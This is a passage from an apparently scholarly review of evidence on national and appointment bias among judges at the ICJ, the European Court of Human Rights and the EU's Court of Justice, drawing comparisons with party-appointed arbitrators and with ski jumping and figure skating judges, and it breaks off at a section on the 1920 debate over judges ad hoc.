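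He finds more grouping among judges when he splits the period into three. From 1946 to 1966, judges from NATO states form a loose group in both kinds of proceeding, often with Latin American judges nearby. The group is fainter in later contentious cases. Judges from former colonial powers and those from former colonies separate in disputes over trusteeship, the system under which some states administered territories on behalf of the international community. In those disputes, the winning side received on average only 62% of nonparty votes, against about 90% in most other kinds of case. He finds no recognizable blocs in disputes about territory and property.

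In the early decades, Chinese judges nominated by the Nationalist government voted close to judges from NATO countries. No Chinese judge sat between 1967 and 1984. After 1985, judges nominated by the People's Republic voted close to the Russian judges. China's language and region had not changed, so neither can explain the shift. The change in political system could explain it, but so could changes in the government choosing the candidates, the candidates' education and the cases before the court.

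Chang also ran regressions to see which ties brought pairs of countries closer. The next table gives his estimates for contentious cases, in the same units as the distance of 50.72 between India and Pakistan. A negative number means a shared tie goes with more similar voting, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Tie shared by both countries | 1946–1966 | 1967–1984 | 1985–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
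| NATO membership | −33.6* | −19.3 | +4.0 |
| Communist bloc | −9.9 | −32.9 | −6.2 |
| Latin America | −12.2* | −7.9 | +7.2 |
| Africa | no estimate | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Middle East | no estimate | +7.3 | +14.0* |

The dissertation's opening summary describes judges as voting closely with colleagues from regional and military allies. Its figures support this for NATO in the early decades and, to some extent, for Latin America in the same period. They do not support it for Africa, and after 1985 pairs of judges from the Middle East voted less alike than other pairs. The NATO effect had also disappeared by then. Judges from mainly Christian countries voted more alike after 1985, but most NATO members are also mainly Christian. When Chang removed religion and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from the equation, a smaller NATO effect reappeared. Judges from Brazil, Russia,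 India and China also voted alike after 1985, but those four countries make only six pairs.

Even the early NATO result calls for caution. The 1,128 pairs in the equation for the full period come from just 48 countries, so one unusual judge affects dozens of pairs, and the estimates from an ordinary regression that treats the pairs as independent will look more precise than they are. Chang also reports that the NATO effect disappears if he includes party judges, because several judges ad hoc from NATO countries voted very differently from the alliance's elected judges. Leaving out party judges is reasonable in a study of nonparty judges, but one of his stated reasons is a poor one, namely that this version of the dataset best demonstrates the significance of his findings.

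Chang also drew 36 tree diagrams, and anyone looking for familiar alliances in that many will find a few by chance. The members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which stayed outside both Cold War blocs, formed no cluster in any of them. Chang suggests that their judges may have been following the policy of non-alignment, but judges following the law would have produced the same result.

### Comparing judges with their countries' diplomats

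Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, estimates an ideal point for each judge from nonunanimous votes up to January 2023. He then relates these to ideal points for states, which earlier researchers had estimated from votes in the UN General Assembly. This method does not require a list of national traits or a fixed set of benchmark judges.

The tool for this is an item response model. Psychologists developed such models to score tests in which the questions differ in difficulty, and the same mathematics works for judges who face different cases. A standard version is:

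P(judge i votes for the applicant on question j) = Φ(bⱼθᵢ − aⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the judge's ideal point, aⱼ measures how hard the question makes it for any judge to side with the applicant, and bⱼ measures how sharply the question divides judges along the scale. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes about 84% and 2 becomes about 98%. Some versions of the model use a slightly different curve.

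Suppose one judge has an ideal point of +1 and another of −1. On a question with b = 1 and a = 0, they vote for the applicant with probabilities of 84% and 16%. If the applicant's case is much better, so that a = −2, the first judge's probability rises to more than 99% and the second's to 84%, so the two will usually agree. On a question with b = 0, ideal points make no difference. The model can thus represent strong and weak claims, as well as disputes unrelated to the usual divisions.

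Nobody observes these three numbers, so a computer searches for the combination that makes the recorded votes most probable. Judges who often take the same side end up close together on the scale. Judges from different decades who never served together can still be compared through long-serving colleagues who sat with both. Manfred Lachs of Poland, for example, sat from 1967 to 1993, and Shigeru Oda of Japan from 1976 to 2003. The scale has no labels, so the researcher has to work out what it represents by looking at which judges are at each end.

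Dyevre finds that judges' votes differ mainly along a pro-Western to anti-Western dimension, as states' votes do in the General Assembly. Judges are more likely to disagree when their countries' positions in the Assembly are further apart. Judges from states with more pro-Western Assembly positions are also less likely to favour anti-Western litigants.

This is better evidence than a tree diagram, because the states' positions come from a separate set of votes by different people. Diplomats vote on instructions from their governments and judges are supposed not to, so the two patterns have no built-in reason to match. The method still has the problem of overlapping traits, though. A single number for a country's position in the Assembly reflects its wealth, political system, alliances and colonial past. That may be why it predicts votes well, but it also means the number can't be used to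 tell which of these traits matters.

Dyevre's result also fits poorly with the two studies of recent votes. Chang found no NATO effect after 1985 once he included overlapping traits, and Ma and Guo found no effect of wealth or democracy after 2005. A Western divide could still exist without exactly matching NATO membership, wealth or democracy. The Cold War decades may also account for much of the pattern, since Dyevre's dataset runs from the court's early years to 2023.

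### What happens when unanimous votes drop out

Researchers can reasonably leave unanimous votes out of an item response model, because these votes don't show which judges are closer to one another. But the results then describe only the votes that divided the court.

If two judges sit together for 100 votes, the bench is unanimous in 60, and the two split in half of the other 40, then they disagree in 50% of the nonunanimous votes but only 20% of all votes. A researcher who looks only at the 40 nonunanimous votes can see accurately how the judges divided in them, but not how often they disagree across all votes.

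Chang found that, across 346 claims in contentious ICJ cases, nonparty judges decided 62% with at most one dissent and more than 83% with fewer than four. Dyevre's finding describes how judges split when they disagree, so it is compatible with a court that agrees most of the time. Bias can still change the result in close cases. Agreement also does not prove impartiality, because if every nonparty judge had the same bias, they would all vote together and none of these methods would detect it.

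### Loyalty, training or honest disagreement

A judge who votes with colleagues from allied states may want those states to win. The judge may also have studied the same textbooks as those colleagues and learned the same approach to reading treaties. Or the judge may hold a considered view, for instance about when states may use force, that is more common in some countries than in others. In all three cases, the judge would be in the same place on Dyevre's scale and on the same branch of Chang's trees.

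Judges with the same training should tend to agree whoever is in court, so evidence about which judges agree is less useful here than evidence about which parties they favour. Training less easily explains why judges from pro-Western states are less favourable to anti-Western litigants. It could still do so if those litigants tend to bring a certain type of claim, such as one about colonial rule or foreign intervention, on which legal traditions differ. A better test would compare cases that raise the same legal question with the parties' alignments reversed, but the ICJ hears so few cases that such pairs are rare.

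Ma and Guo doubt that cultural or political influence on votes is necessarily improper, because every legal system leaves judges some discretion and they exercise it according to habits formed by their education. They quote the international lawyer Thomas Franck, who concluded from this that "there can be no man impartial in disputes between States". Their argument works well for sincere differences over what a treaty means, but less well if a judge's reading changes with the identity of the party relying on it. A regression of votes on national traits cannot distinguish the two cases.

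Some judges' leanings have nothing to do with their countries. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes remarks attributed to Judge Julia Sebutinde of Uganda, who sat in South Africa's genocide case against Israel. She reportedly said that the Lord was counting on her to stand on Israel's side, and that the whole world was against Israel, "including my country". The International Commission of Jurists, a non-governmental organization, asked the court's President to investigate. If the reports are accurate, she was strongly attached to one party even though she knew that her own government disagreed. A model that represents her by Uganda's income, majority religion or votes in the General Assembly would not capture that attachment.

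## Dissents in European courts as a test of causes

Researchers are better able to find out why national judges favour their own states at the ECtHR than at the ICJ, because the ECtHR decides far more cases, its judges publish their dissents, and a judge from the accused state always takes part. Researchers have found national bias there, and judges' concern for their careers appears to cause some of it. They have found no sign that judges systematically favour their countries' allies. The judges disagree mostly about how much freedom the court should leave to governments.

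### What Strasbourg offers that The Hague does not

Almost every case at the ECtHR is a complaint by an individual against a state. *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments* (Voeten 2007) reports that the court delivered 72 judgments in 1996, 889 in 2001 and 1,560 in 2006. The growth followed a 1998 reform that gave individuals in every member state direct access to the court. Ma and Guo, by comparison, had eighteen usable ICJ cases from twelve years.

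At the European Court of Human Rights, a chamber of seven judges hears an ordinary case, and the parties can ask a Grand Chamber of seventeen to hear it again. Each member state has one judge on the court, who sits whenever that state is the respondent. If the elected judge cannot sit, an ad hoc judge does. *Selection and Appointment in International Adjudication* (Larsson, Squatrito and colleagues, 2022) explains that these national judges help their colleagues understand domestic law, especially when the documents are in a language the others cannot read.

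The national judge also sits in many cases against other states, which provides a second baseline. At the ICJ, researchers can compare a party judge with the rest of the bench. At the ECtHR they can also compare the judge's behaviour at home with the same judge's behaviour elsewhere:

home effect = (judge's gap from colleagues in home-state cases) − (judge's gap from colleagues in other cases)

Suppose a judge votes for the government in 60% of cases against foreign states, while colleagues in the same cases do so 40% of the time. In cases against the judge's home state, the figures are 75% and 45%. The gap is 30 points in home-state cases and 20 points in the others, so the home effect is 10 points. The other 20 points reflect a general readiness to side with governments. This comparison is impossible for an ICJ judge ad hoc who sits in only one case.

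Judges at the ECtHR, like elected judges at the ICJ, take office before most of their cases arise, so governments can't choose them to suit a particular dispute.

The published votes still don't show everything national judges do. In the procedure Voeten describes, the national judge was usually the rapporteur, the judge who first examines an application and recommends what to do with it. The rapporteur could send it to a committee of herself and two colleagues, which could dismiss it by unanimous vote. Most applications ended there. If a national judge steered awkward complaints towards dismissal at this stage, the published dissents would not show it. The complaints that survived would be stronger on average, so the judge might vote against the home state quite often.

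### Disagreement over the reach of the court

In 2005 the Grand Chamber ruled that Britain's ban on voting by convicted prisoners violated the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty the court applies. Five of the seventeen judges dissented, warning that the court "is not a legislator". Voeten uses the case to illustrate the judges' main division, over the "margin of appreciation", the latitude a state has when individual rights conflict with its national interests or values. The judges also split over this latitude when the court allowed Turkey to ban headscarves in public universities. The majority deferred to Turkey's constitutional commitment to secularism, while Judge Tulkens of Belgium objected that Turkey should not be allowed to depart so far from other member states' practice.

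Voeten calls judges who want a narrow margin activist and those who want a broad one restrained. By his definition, an activist judge is more likely than a restrained one to rule for the applicant on the same facts. He estimated an ideal point for each judge from all dissents between 1955 and June 2006, using the same methods that researchers use to place US Supreme Court justices on a scale from liberal to conservative. At the ECtHR, the main dimension ran from activism to restraint.

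Voeten next asked what explains a judge's position on this scale. Governments that favoured European integration appointed more activist judges. So did governments hoping to join the European Union, for which an activist appointment was a way to signal commitment to human rights. The human rights record of a judge's country did not explain the judge's position, and neither did its legal culture. The finding on legal culture is evidence against the idea that similar legal training makes judges vote alike, at least for this kind of disagreement.

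Governments had wide discretion in choosing judges. Each proposed three candidates and could rank them, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the court's parent organization, usually elected the government's favourite. Judges served six-year terms and could seek re-election. Voeten mentions an Austrian judge, a former Social Democratic parliamentarian, who lost his seat after his party lost an election. In Moldova, a newly elected communist government that had promised to send "real patriots" abroad removed Judge Tudor Pantiru.

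These cases support Voeten's interpretation, but they also fit another one. Voeten treats the link between governments and judges mainly as evidence that governments select judges who share their views. A judge who hopes for a second term could also adjust to the government's views after taking office. When terms are renewable, either process would produce an activist judge from a country whose government favors activism.

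The finding also affects how to interpret a vote for the home state. Restrained judges will often find for their home governments simply because they often find for governments in general. Counting all such votes as national bias would overstate the bias of restrained judges and understate that of activist judges.

### Culture, alliances, careers and convictions

Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) uses the court's dissents to compare several explanations of how judges vote, each of which predicts a different pattern.

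| Possible influence | Where it should appear | What Voeten found |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Judges favour states with a legal culture like their own | No evidence of systematic bias |
| Geopolitics | Judges favour states with close ties to their own | No evidence of systematic bias |
| Career insecurity | Judges with more to lose favour their own government | Some evidence |
| Views on the court's role | Some judges defer to governments more than others, whichever state is accused | The strongest evidence |
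| A socialist past | Judges from former socialist countries treat such governments differently | More findings of violations, including against their own government |

Career insecurity is the hardest of these causes to measure because judges don't state their ambitions, so Voeten looked at their circumstances. A judge close to compulsory retirement has little reason to worry about another term. A judge whose Strasbourg salary is far above the pay available at home has more to lose by displeasing the government, and a former diplomat may want to return to a career that the foreign ministry controls. If judges with more to lose voted like the others in cases against their own states, career motives would be an unlikely explanation for national bias. Voeten found some evidence that career insecurity makes judges more favourable to the home government, but he considers the evidence for the influence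 of judges' policy views much stronger.

None of these measures isolates career motives. A judge near retirement is also older and usually more experienced, while a former diplomat may have spent decades defending the state's positions and come to believe in them. Votes for the state would then reflect identification with it, or selection, and would continue even if the judge had no further ambitions. Comparing different judges is therefore a weak way to separate the effect of a career motive from the effects of other traits of the judges who have one.

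Judges from former socialist countries were more likely to find violations against their own governments and against other former socialist governments. This is the most surprising result, because a simple theory of national loyalty predicts that they would protect their own governments. Voeten suggests that they wanted to correct a particular set of injustices. They may have identified with their country and still distrusted its officials, police and courts, which many of them had known under the old system. They may also have recognized abuses that colleagues from elsewhere missed, in which case their closeness to the facts improved the court's judgments.

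Voeten's earlier finding on appointments offers another explanation, though an incomplete one. Many former socialist states were trying to join the European Union and so had reason to send activist judges to Strasbourg. But general activism would make those judges harder on every state, not on former socialist governments in particular.

### Why alliances matter less here

Voeten found no evidence of geopolitical bias at the ECtHR, whereas in older models of ICJ voting, nonparty judges tended to favour states like their own. One reason for the difference is that when two states meet at the ICJ, a vote against an ally helps the opposing state. At the ECtHR the opponent is normally a prisoner, a property owner or someone whose trial took too long, so a French judge who finds against Germany does not help a rival of Germany.

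The stakes for the state are usually lower too. The ECtHR can order it to compensate the victim and can request other remedies, but it does not award territory to a neighbour. Some judgments force changes in national law, and those on Russian abuses in Chechnya were extremely contentious politically. But such cases are a small part of a caseload that also includes many complaints about slow courts in Italy and Poland. If geopolitical bias appears only in a few sensitive cases, it could be undetectable in an average over the whole caseload.

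The ECtHR's member states are also more alike than the UN's. They have all accepted the same human rights treaty, and many belong to the European Union or were trying to join it. They therefore vary less on a scale from pro-Western to anti-Western, like the one Dyevre found at the ICJ. The period may matter as well, because most of the ECtHR's judgments up to 2006 came after the Cold War. Chang and Ma and Guo also found weaker bloc ties in the ICJ's recent votes, so some of the apparent difference between the two courts may come from comparing different decades.

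A judge's home state can have an interest in a case against another state. The ruling on Britain's ban on prisoners voting indirectly affected twelve other countries with similar bans, and a judge from one of them could have protected the ban at home by siding with Britain. Larsson and colleagues, citing Voeten, report that judges favour the state that nominated them when it is accused of a violation but do not otherwise vote according to its interests. In more recent work on the period when the court faced populist attacks and pressure for reform, Molbæk-Steensig warns that governments could also press their own judges in cases against other states. Researchers who look only at cases against the home state would miss this.

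### Elected judges and their ad hoc replacements

Smaller studies of the ECtHR disagree about national bias, partly because they measure different things. In *Rules of Law from Westport to Wladiwostok*, Bruinsma and de Blois tested the hypothesis that a judge would dissent more often when the majority found a violation by the judge's own country. They found no effect of national background in votes from 1991 to 1995 and called the ECtHR a truly international court. But they also found some striking examples of national bias in the separate opinions.

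Their null result is not strong evidence against Voeten's, because the court was still delivering few judgments and a modest bias could easily go unnoticed over five years. Kuijer's *Voting Behaviour and National Bias in the European Court of Human Rights*, another small study from the 1990s, did find national bias. But his 94% figure may not describe this court.

Bruinsma returned to the question in *The Room at the Top* (2008), which covers separate opinions in 106 Grand Chamber cases from November 1998 to September 2006. This time he found that judges were more favorable to their home country when it was the respondent, and that this was more true of ad hoc judges than of elected judges.

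Comparing these two groups helps separate the effect of selection from that of nationality. Both represent the respondent state on the bench, but the government chooses an ad hoc judge after it learns of the complaint. If nationality alone caused the bias, the two groups should favour the state about equally. Ad hoc judges favour it more, which suggests that selection for a particular case adds to the bias. The reason could be agreement with the government's argument, gratitude for the appointment or hope of another one, but the comparison does not show which. At the ICJ, by contrast, Chang found that elected and ad hoc judges support their own side at nearly the same rate.

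Bruinsma also found that judges from the newer member states in Central and Eastern Europe wrote significantly fewer separate opinions than judges from the older members, so dissents reveal less about them. A judge who disagrees with the majority but rarely says so will appear more moderate than he or she is in any estimate based on dissents.

### Removing the second term

In 2010 the member states replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms, which provided a better test of career motives. The new rule applied to judges already on the bench, so researchers could compare the same people before and after they lost the chance of reappointment. Their nationality, education and earlier careers had not changed. If they had favoured their governments only because they identified with them, the reform should have made no difference.

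Judges became significantly less likely to vote for the states that had nominated them once those states could no longer offer them another term. This makes it hard to attribute all national bias to sincere agreement, and it supports Voeten's more tentative evidence about career insecurity.

Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, studied the same reform by reading what judges wrote. They point out that a vote is poor proof of independence, because there is often no outcome that only an independent judge would choose. A judge may vote against the home state because its violation is obvious. A separate opinion is more revealing, since it is optional and its author can use it to defend or criticize the government.

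After the reform, judges wrote more separate opinions. More of these criticized the state that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it. The general increase in separate opinions might explain the additional criticism, but it can't explain the drop in defences. Judges on non-renewable terms were also more likely to treat a violation as a systemic problem and to advise their own states on how to carry out judgments and protect rights better. A judge who expected to ask the government for another term would have had good reason to leave out such advice.

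Around this time, the ECtHR was also undergoing wider reform and facing growing hostility from some governments. Judges may have become more outspoken in response to criticism of the court, or governments may have begun choosing different people once they knew they could not assess them again later. These possibilities are a bigger problem for a comparison of older and newer judges than for one that follows the same judges across the change.

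A single term also doesn't stop a government from rewarding a loyal judge with another prestigious post, as Stiansen notes in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*. The reform may even have made such posts more important to younger judges, who now know they will need a new job after nine years. Any drop in favouritism after 2010 therefore measures only the effect of reappointment, and the full effect of career motives could be larger.

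### Looking for bias where votes are secret

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which sits in Luxembourg and rules on EU law, publishes a single judgment without dissents and keeps its votes secret. Researchers therefore can't compare how its judges voted in the same case. Member states formally appoint the judges by consensus, but in practice each state picks one.

Alternatively, if many similar cases go to small panels, a researcher can test whether a state loses less often when its own judge is on the panel. This comparison is fair only if the court assigns cases without regard to how strong they are. Even then, it can easily miss a judge's bias, because one vote rarely decides the result.

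If each judge on a panel of five independently votes against the state with a probability of 80%, the state will lose about 94% of its cases. If one of the five is a national who always votes for the state, it will still lose about 82%. An increase of 80 percentage points in one judge's support for the state therefore changes the results by only 12 points. A weaker bias would be almost impossible to detect from outcomes without a very large number of cases.

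Judgments name the judge-rapporteur, who prepares the case, so researchers could also study that role. But Larsson and colleagues report that the court does not normally make judges rapporteurs in cases from the states that nominated them, although those judges may still take part in the decision. This keeps national judges out of an influential role, but it also leaves researchers few cases in which to test how they would use it.

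Hermansen and Naurin, in *Shaping the bench*, studied which judges governments reappointed. They found that ideology and a judge's impact within the court both mattered. High-impact judges were more likely to keep their seats where the court assigned influential positions selectively and openly, which let governments see which judges were influential. Governments did not favour high-impact judges in the same way where the court assigned positions without such selection.

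Secret voting did not protect judges from losing their seats over ideology. A government may learn enough about a judge's views from the judge's earlier career, public reputation and work as rapporteur, so hiding votes may not prevent punishment as defenders of secrecy assume. Hermansen and Naurin found that governments at this court act on judges' views when deciding whom to keep, which is a condition for the career motive to work. They did not test whether judges responded by favouring their own states. Secrecy therefore removes the evidence outsiders would use to detect national bias but leaves in place one reason a judge might have for it.

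## Experiments and sports panels that isolate appointment and nationality

Researchers cannot tell from court votes alone how much national bias comes from a judge's nationality, from the appointment itself, or from a government's choice of someone who already agrees with it. In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, Puig and Strezhnev (2017) isolated the effect of appointment. They told arbitrators at random which side had appointed them and found that this alone changed their decisions. Winter sports provide evidence on nationality because judges from several countries mark the same performance. These judges favour their compatriots. In ski jumping, the other judges compensate for this bias, while in figure skating, judges appear to trade favours.

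### Telling arbitrators who appointed them

Arbitration is a private alternative to a court. A typical tribunal has three members: each party appoints one, and the third is chosen through a procedure meant to be neutral. Puig (2016), in *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, distinguishes choosing a sympathetic arbitrator from what he calls an affiliation effect, a bias toward the appointing party that the appointment itself creates, even in someone trying to stay neutral. Researchers cannot separate the two using past awards because parties choose arbitrators so carefully. Gicquello (2022), in *Biased or Not Biased?*, notes that parties spend considerable time and money finding the "right" arbitrator.

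Random assignment removes selection effects because no party chooses its arbitrator. Puig and Strezhnev describe their method most fully in a companion paper, *The David Effect and ISDS* (2017). In autumn 2015 they emailed people on the lists of arbitral institutions and asked them to read a short account of an invented dispute, in which a foreign company accused a state of expropriating its infrastructure project. They randomly told participants that the company had appointed them, that the state had, that the two had appointed them by agreement, or only that they were on the tribunal. They also randomly varied which side the account said had won.

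The participants then decided who should pay the legal costs. The loser could pay all or part of the winner's costs, or each side could bear its own. Puig and Strezhnev chose this question because the rules leave it largely to the arbitrators' discretion, and because a decision on the merits would have needed too long an account of the facts. Each participant also judged a second, commercial dispute. The appointing side stayed the same in both disputes so that participants wouldn't guess it was being studied.

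In Puig's experiment with 266 participants, some believed that one party had appointed them, while others had a "blind" appointment and did not know which side had chosen them. The first group was roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay the costs.

The imaginary party could not pay the participants or appoint them again, so the effect does not depend on an actual reward. The effect could still be a habit that arbitrators have learned from real cases, where pleasing the appointing party may be rewarded.

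### How far the result reaches

Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, calls the experiment important but doubts that it captures how tribunals behave. She quotes Susan Franck, who has run experiments on arbitrators herself, contrasting a survey of thirty to forty minutes with living through a case for two or three years. This is a fair objection to using the 20-point figure as an estimate for real disputes. The true effect could be smaller, because a long case provides far more evidence, or larger, because arbitrators spend those years knowing who appointed them.

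Franck and her colleagues also object that winning investors reliably recover their costs and winning states do not. This criticism is weaker because Puig and Strezhnev assigned the winner and the appointing side independently, so any general habit of favouring winning investors should affect every appointment group about equally.

The sample is a bigger worry. Puig and Strezhnev sent 28,832 emails, many of them to dead addresses, and 257 people completed the investment dispute scenario. About 16% of them had served in an investor-state case. The sample had more Americans (27% against 16%) and more people in private practice (92% against 69%) than the group of arbitrators who had recently sat at the World Bank's investment arbitration centre. These differences would distort the result only if the missing arbitrators react differently to being appointed, and nobody knows whether they do.

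The experiment also does not show that hiding the appointing side would make arbitrators impartial. The blind group was the baseline, so its lean towards an appointing party was zero by design. In a real blind appointment, the parties could still choose arbitrators inclined to favour them, and a nominee known for siding with investors might guess who had picked him. Puig's chapter *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* treats the method as promising because it lets parties help form the tribunal, but accepts that it has limits and practical problems. Hiding the appointing side would be harder still at the ICJ, where a judge ad hoc is often a national of the state that appointed him.

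### Appointment without shared nationality

Arbitration rules often bar anyone who shares a party's nationality, so real tribunals show the effect of party appointment without a national tie. Rogers reviews two counts of separate opinions in investment cases. Albert Jan van den Berg found that nearly all those written by party-appointed arbitrators favoured the appointing party. Puig classified 54 separate opinions and found that about 65% favoured the appointing party, none opposed it, and the other 19 did not clearly favour either side. Rogers objects that both treated every separate opinion as a dissent, including some that agreed with the result and differed on a small point.

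Separate opinions are also uncommon in arbitration. Tribunals were unanimous in 78% of van den Berg's cases and in 83 to 84% of Puig's. In Ma and Guo's ICJ cases, about three-quarters of the losing states' judges dissented. Arbitrators appointed by the losing side therefore dissent much less often than the losing states' judges at the ICJ.

The lack of a national tie is unlikely to explain this, because Chang found that foreign judges ad hoc supported the appointing state about as often as its own nationals did. A better explanation is that tribunals can compromise on the amount of money awarded, so an arbitrator may secure a lower award for the losing side by joining the majority. Arbitrators may also fear that dissenting will hurt their careers. Anton Strezhnev found that dissenters were later appointed less often as the presiding member, though parties did not appoint them less often.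 Either way, arbitrators can be quite partisan even when their award is unanimous.

Researchers can detect the separate effects of selection when they can see the candidates who were not chosen. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2018) studied two decades of disputes between American investors and securities firms. Both sides received the same randomly generated list of arbitrators, so the researchers could compare those selected with the rest. They could not do the same for judges ad hoc, because no government publishes the list from which it picks one.

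Rogers describes a 2020 experiment on trust in tribunals by Maria Laura Marceddu and Pietro Ortolani, who asked academics, activists, journalists and policymakers about different kinds of tribunal. The participants preferred permanent judges to people the parties appoint for one case. But Marceddu and Ortolani deliberately recruited from critics of investment arbitration, and their description of the permanent court mentioned human rights, which may have made it more attractive. Party appointment can reassure the parties even if it puts off outsiders. In a 2017 survey by the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner, 79% of respondents said that it gave a party more confidence in the process.

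### Home bias when everyone marks the same performance

Differences between cases complicate every study of court votes. Sports judging avoids this problem because all the judges on a panel score the same performance. In ski jumping, for example, a Finnish judge and four foreign judges watch the same jump. If the Finnish judge marks Finns higher than his colleagues do, and doesn't do the same for other jumpers, the difference is his home bias.

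Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that judges in ski jumping and figure skating score their compatriots higher than other judges do. They appear to adjust this favouritism according to the stakes, how closely they are watched and how subjective the mark is. Part of the bias therefore looks deliberate, since a fixed preference for the home style would not change with how closely judges are watched.

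Science Norway reports that one country's ski jumping judges favour their compatriots by an average of 0.22 points. Judges' marks for a single jump normally differ by a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so the bias is about three-quarters as large as ordinary disagreement. Since judges mark in steps of half a point, they would produce this average by adding half a point to slightly fewer than half of their compatriots' jumps.

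The bias also tends to be greater among judges from countries with more perceived corruption, though Science Norway does not take this as evidence that the judges themselves are corrupt. Because the bias varies between countries, the biases of two opposing judges may not cancel out. If one judge adds 0.3 points for his compatriot and the other adds 0.1, the first judge's compatriot keeps an advantage.

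### Compensation and vote trading

The effect of national bias depends as much on the rest of the panel as on the biased judge. Zitzewitz found that ski jumping judges compensate for one another's nationalism, which he attributes to a taste for fairness. In figure skating, he found signs of bloc judging and vote trading, in which judges support each other's favourites.

Judges who offset a colleague's expected bias and judges who trade votes both distort the baseline against which that colleague's bias is measured, as bloc bias does on a court. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points for a compatriot and his colleagues, expecting this, each take off 0.1. The gap between his score and theirs is then 0.4, although his own bias is 0.3. Vote trading makes him look less biased than he is, because his colleagues raise their scores too. A researcher can separate these effects by checking what foreign judges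 give the same athlete when no compatriot is on the panel.

Zitzewitz links the difference between the sports to who selects the judges. Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014) quotes his explanation that the international federation chooses ski jumping judges for events like the Olympics and picks the least biased, while national federations choose figure skating judges and pick the most biased. Ski jumping judges are less nationalistic at lesser competitions, apparently to protect their chance of judging at the Olympics. Figure skating judges are more nationalistic at lesser competitions, and Zitzewitz suspects that pressure from their federations makes some of them more biased than they would like to be.

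Two sports are a small sample, and they differ in other ways. For example, distance counts for much of a ski jumper's score, which leaves judges less of the score to trade. Judges' behaviour at lesser competitions is better evidence, since it shows judges in each sport adapting to the people who decide their next assignment. This is consistent with what happened at the ECtHR, where judges became less favourable to their governments once those governments could no longer reappoint them.

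The best-known vote-trading scandal came at the 2002 Winter Olympics. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions*, the French judge Marie-Reine Le Gougne said that her federation had pressed her to favour the Russian pair, who took gold ahead of the Canadians. France was suspected of expecting Russian help in ice dancing in return. The International Olympic Committee later gave the Canadians a duplicate gold medal. Neither of the two leading pairs was French, so a rule that removed judges only when their own athletes were competing for the medal would not have removed Le Gougne.

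### Dropping extreme marks and hiding judges' names

To guard against a biased judge, ski jumping organizers drop the highest and lowest of the five judges' marks for each jump. The table shows an invented jump for which the five honest marks are 17.5, 18, 18, 18 and 18.5.

| What the judges do | Average of all five | Average of the middle three |
|---|---|---|
| All five mark honestly | 18.00 | 18.00 |
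| One judge raises an 18 to 19 | 18.20 | 18.17 |
| One judge raises an 18 to 20 | 18.40 | 18.17 |
| Two judges each raise an 18 to 19 | 18.40 | 18.50 |

Dropping the highest and lowest marks limits what one judge can achieve, since a mark of 20 helps no more than a 19. It doesn't remove the bias, because the inflated mark is dropped instead of an honest 18.5, which stays in the average. If two judges cooperate, dropping marks makes the bias worse in this example, because only one of their inflated marks is dropped and the other counts for a third of the result instead of a fifth.

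Excluding extreme marks can also discard the mark of an honest judge who alone noticed a fault. Zitzewitz told The Christian Science Monitor that the practice looks good but "may come at a real cost". He thinks it matters more to have participants who want a fair result, and suggests that a strong but disinterested leader could have restrained the figure skating judges.

After the 2002 scandal, figure skating's governing body stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. Anonymity should make vote trading harder, because a judge who sells a vote must be able to prove that he delivered it. But it also stops journalists and researchers from identifying a biased judge. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014), Zitzewitz compared skaters' results with and without a compatriot on the panel, which he could do without knowing who gave each mark. The advantage of having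 a compatriot on the panel rose slightly after the reform. Secrecy therefore did not achieve its purpose, though other parts of the judging system changed at the same time and may have affected the result.

### From a panel to a court

Dropping extreme marks is meant to limit how far one judge can sway a sports panel's score. A vote on a court already has that limit, because a passionate vote for the home state counts the same as a reluctant one. The votes of the two opposing parties' judges usually cancel out, so excluding both judges would rarely change the winner, but the court would lose their contribution to the deliberations.

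Vote trading is possible on a court, but harder. The two party judges in a case want opposite results, so they can trade only if the judgment decides several points. In a boundary dispute, one state may care most about an island and the other about fishing waters, and each judge could give way on the point that matters less to his side. If votes were counted claim by claim, this bargain would look like independence. Elected judges sit together for years, so they could also trade across cases. Chang found no lasting blocs in contentious cases, which is evidence against a stable arrangement of this kind, but his data would not reveal occasional trades.

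International judges must also defend a result in writing, whereas a figure skating judge only has to give a mark. Having to give reasons makes a baseless vote embarrassing, but it restrains bias less when each side has a respectable argument. Elected judges have long terms and protected salaries, so their incentives differ from those of arbitrators, who depend on repeat business. Puig and Strezhnev's result therefore applies most directly to judges ad hoc and provides little evidence about how an elected judge's nationality affects a vote.

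Rogers would keep party-appointed arbitrators because every tribunal has biases, whoever chooses its members. In her view, each appointee offsets the other and also challenges a majority that has agreed too quickly. Her argument works best when members' biases run in opposite directions. Puig and Strezhnev's companion paper found a bias that runs in one direction. Arbitrators were about 14 percentage points more likely to make the loser pay some or all of the costs when the winner came from the poorer group of countries. If all three members share that sympathy, letting each side appoint one does not offset it. Puig and Strezhnev also cite research in which group discussion strengthened shared biases.

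## Records and practice of the judge ad hoc

A state with no national on the ICJ's bench may choose a judge ad hoc for its case. Jurists designed this arrangement in 1920, mainly to win governments' confidence in the new court, and states have kept it. The two sides' judges can roughly cancel each other's votes, but they cannot correct a bias that the other judges share. Some critics want judges to step aside whenever their own state is a party, but under the current rules that would probably let the state replace an elected judge with one it has picked for the dispute.

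### The debate of 1920

An Advisory Committee of Jurists drafted the PCIJ's statute. Its ten members, all men, met at the Peace Palace in The Hague from 16 June to 24 July 1920. They had to decide whether a judge whose own state was a party to a case should withdraw, sit, or sit with a judge added for the other party. They also considered assessors, who would advise the court but have no vote.

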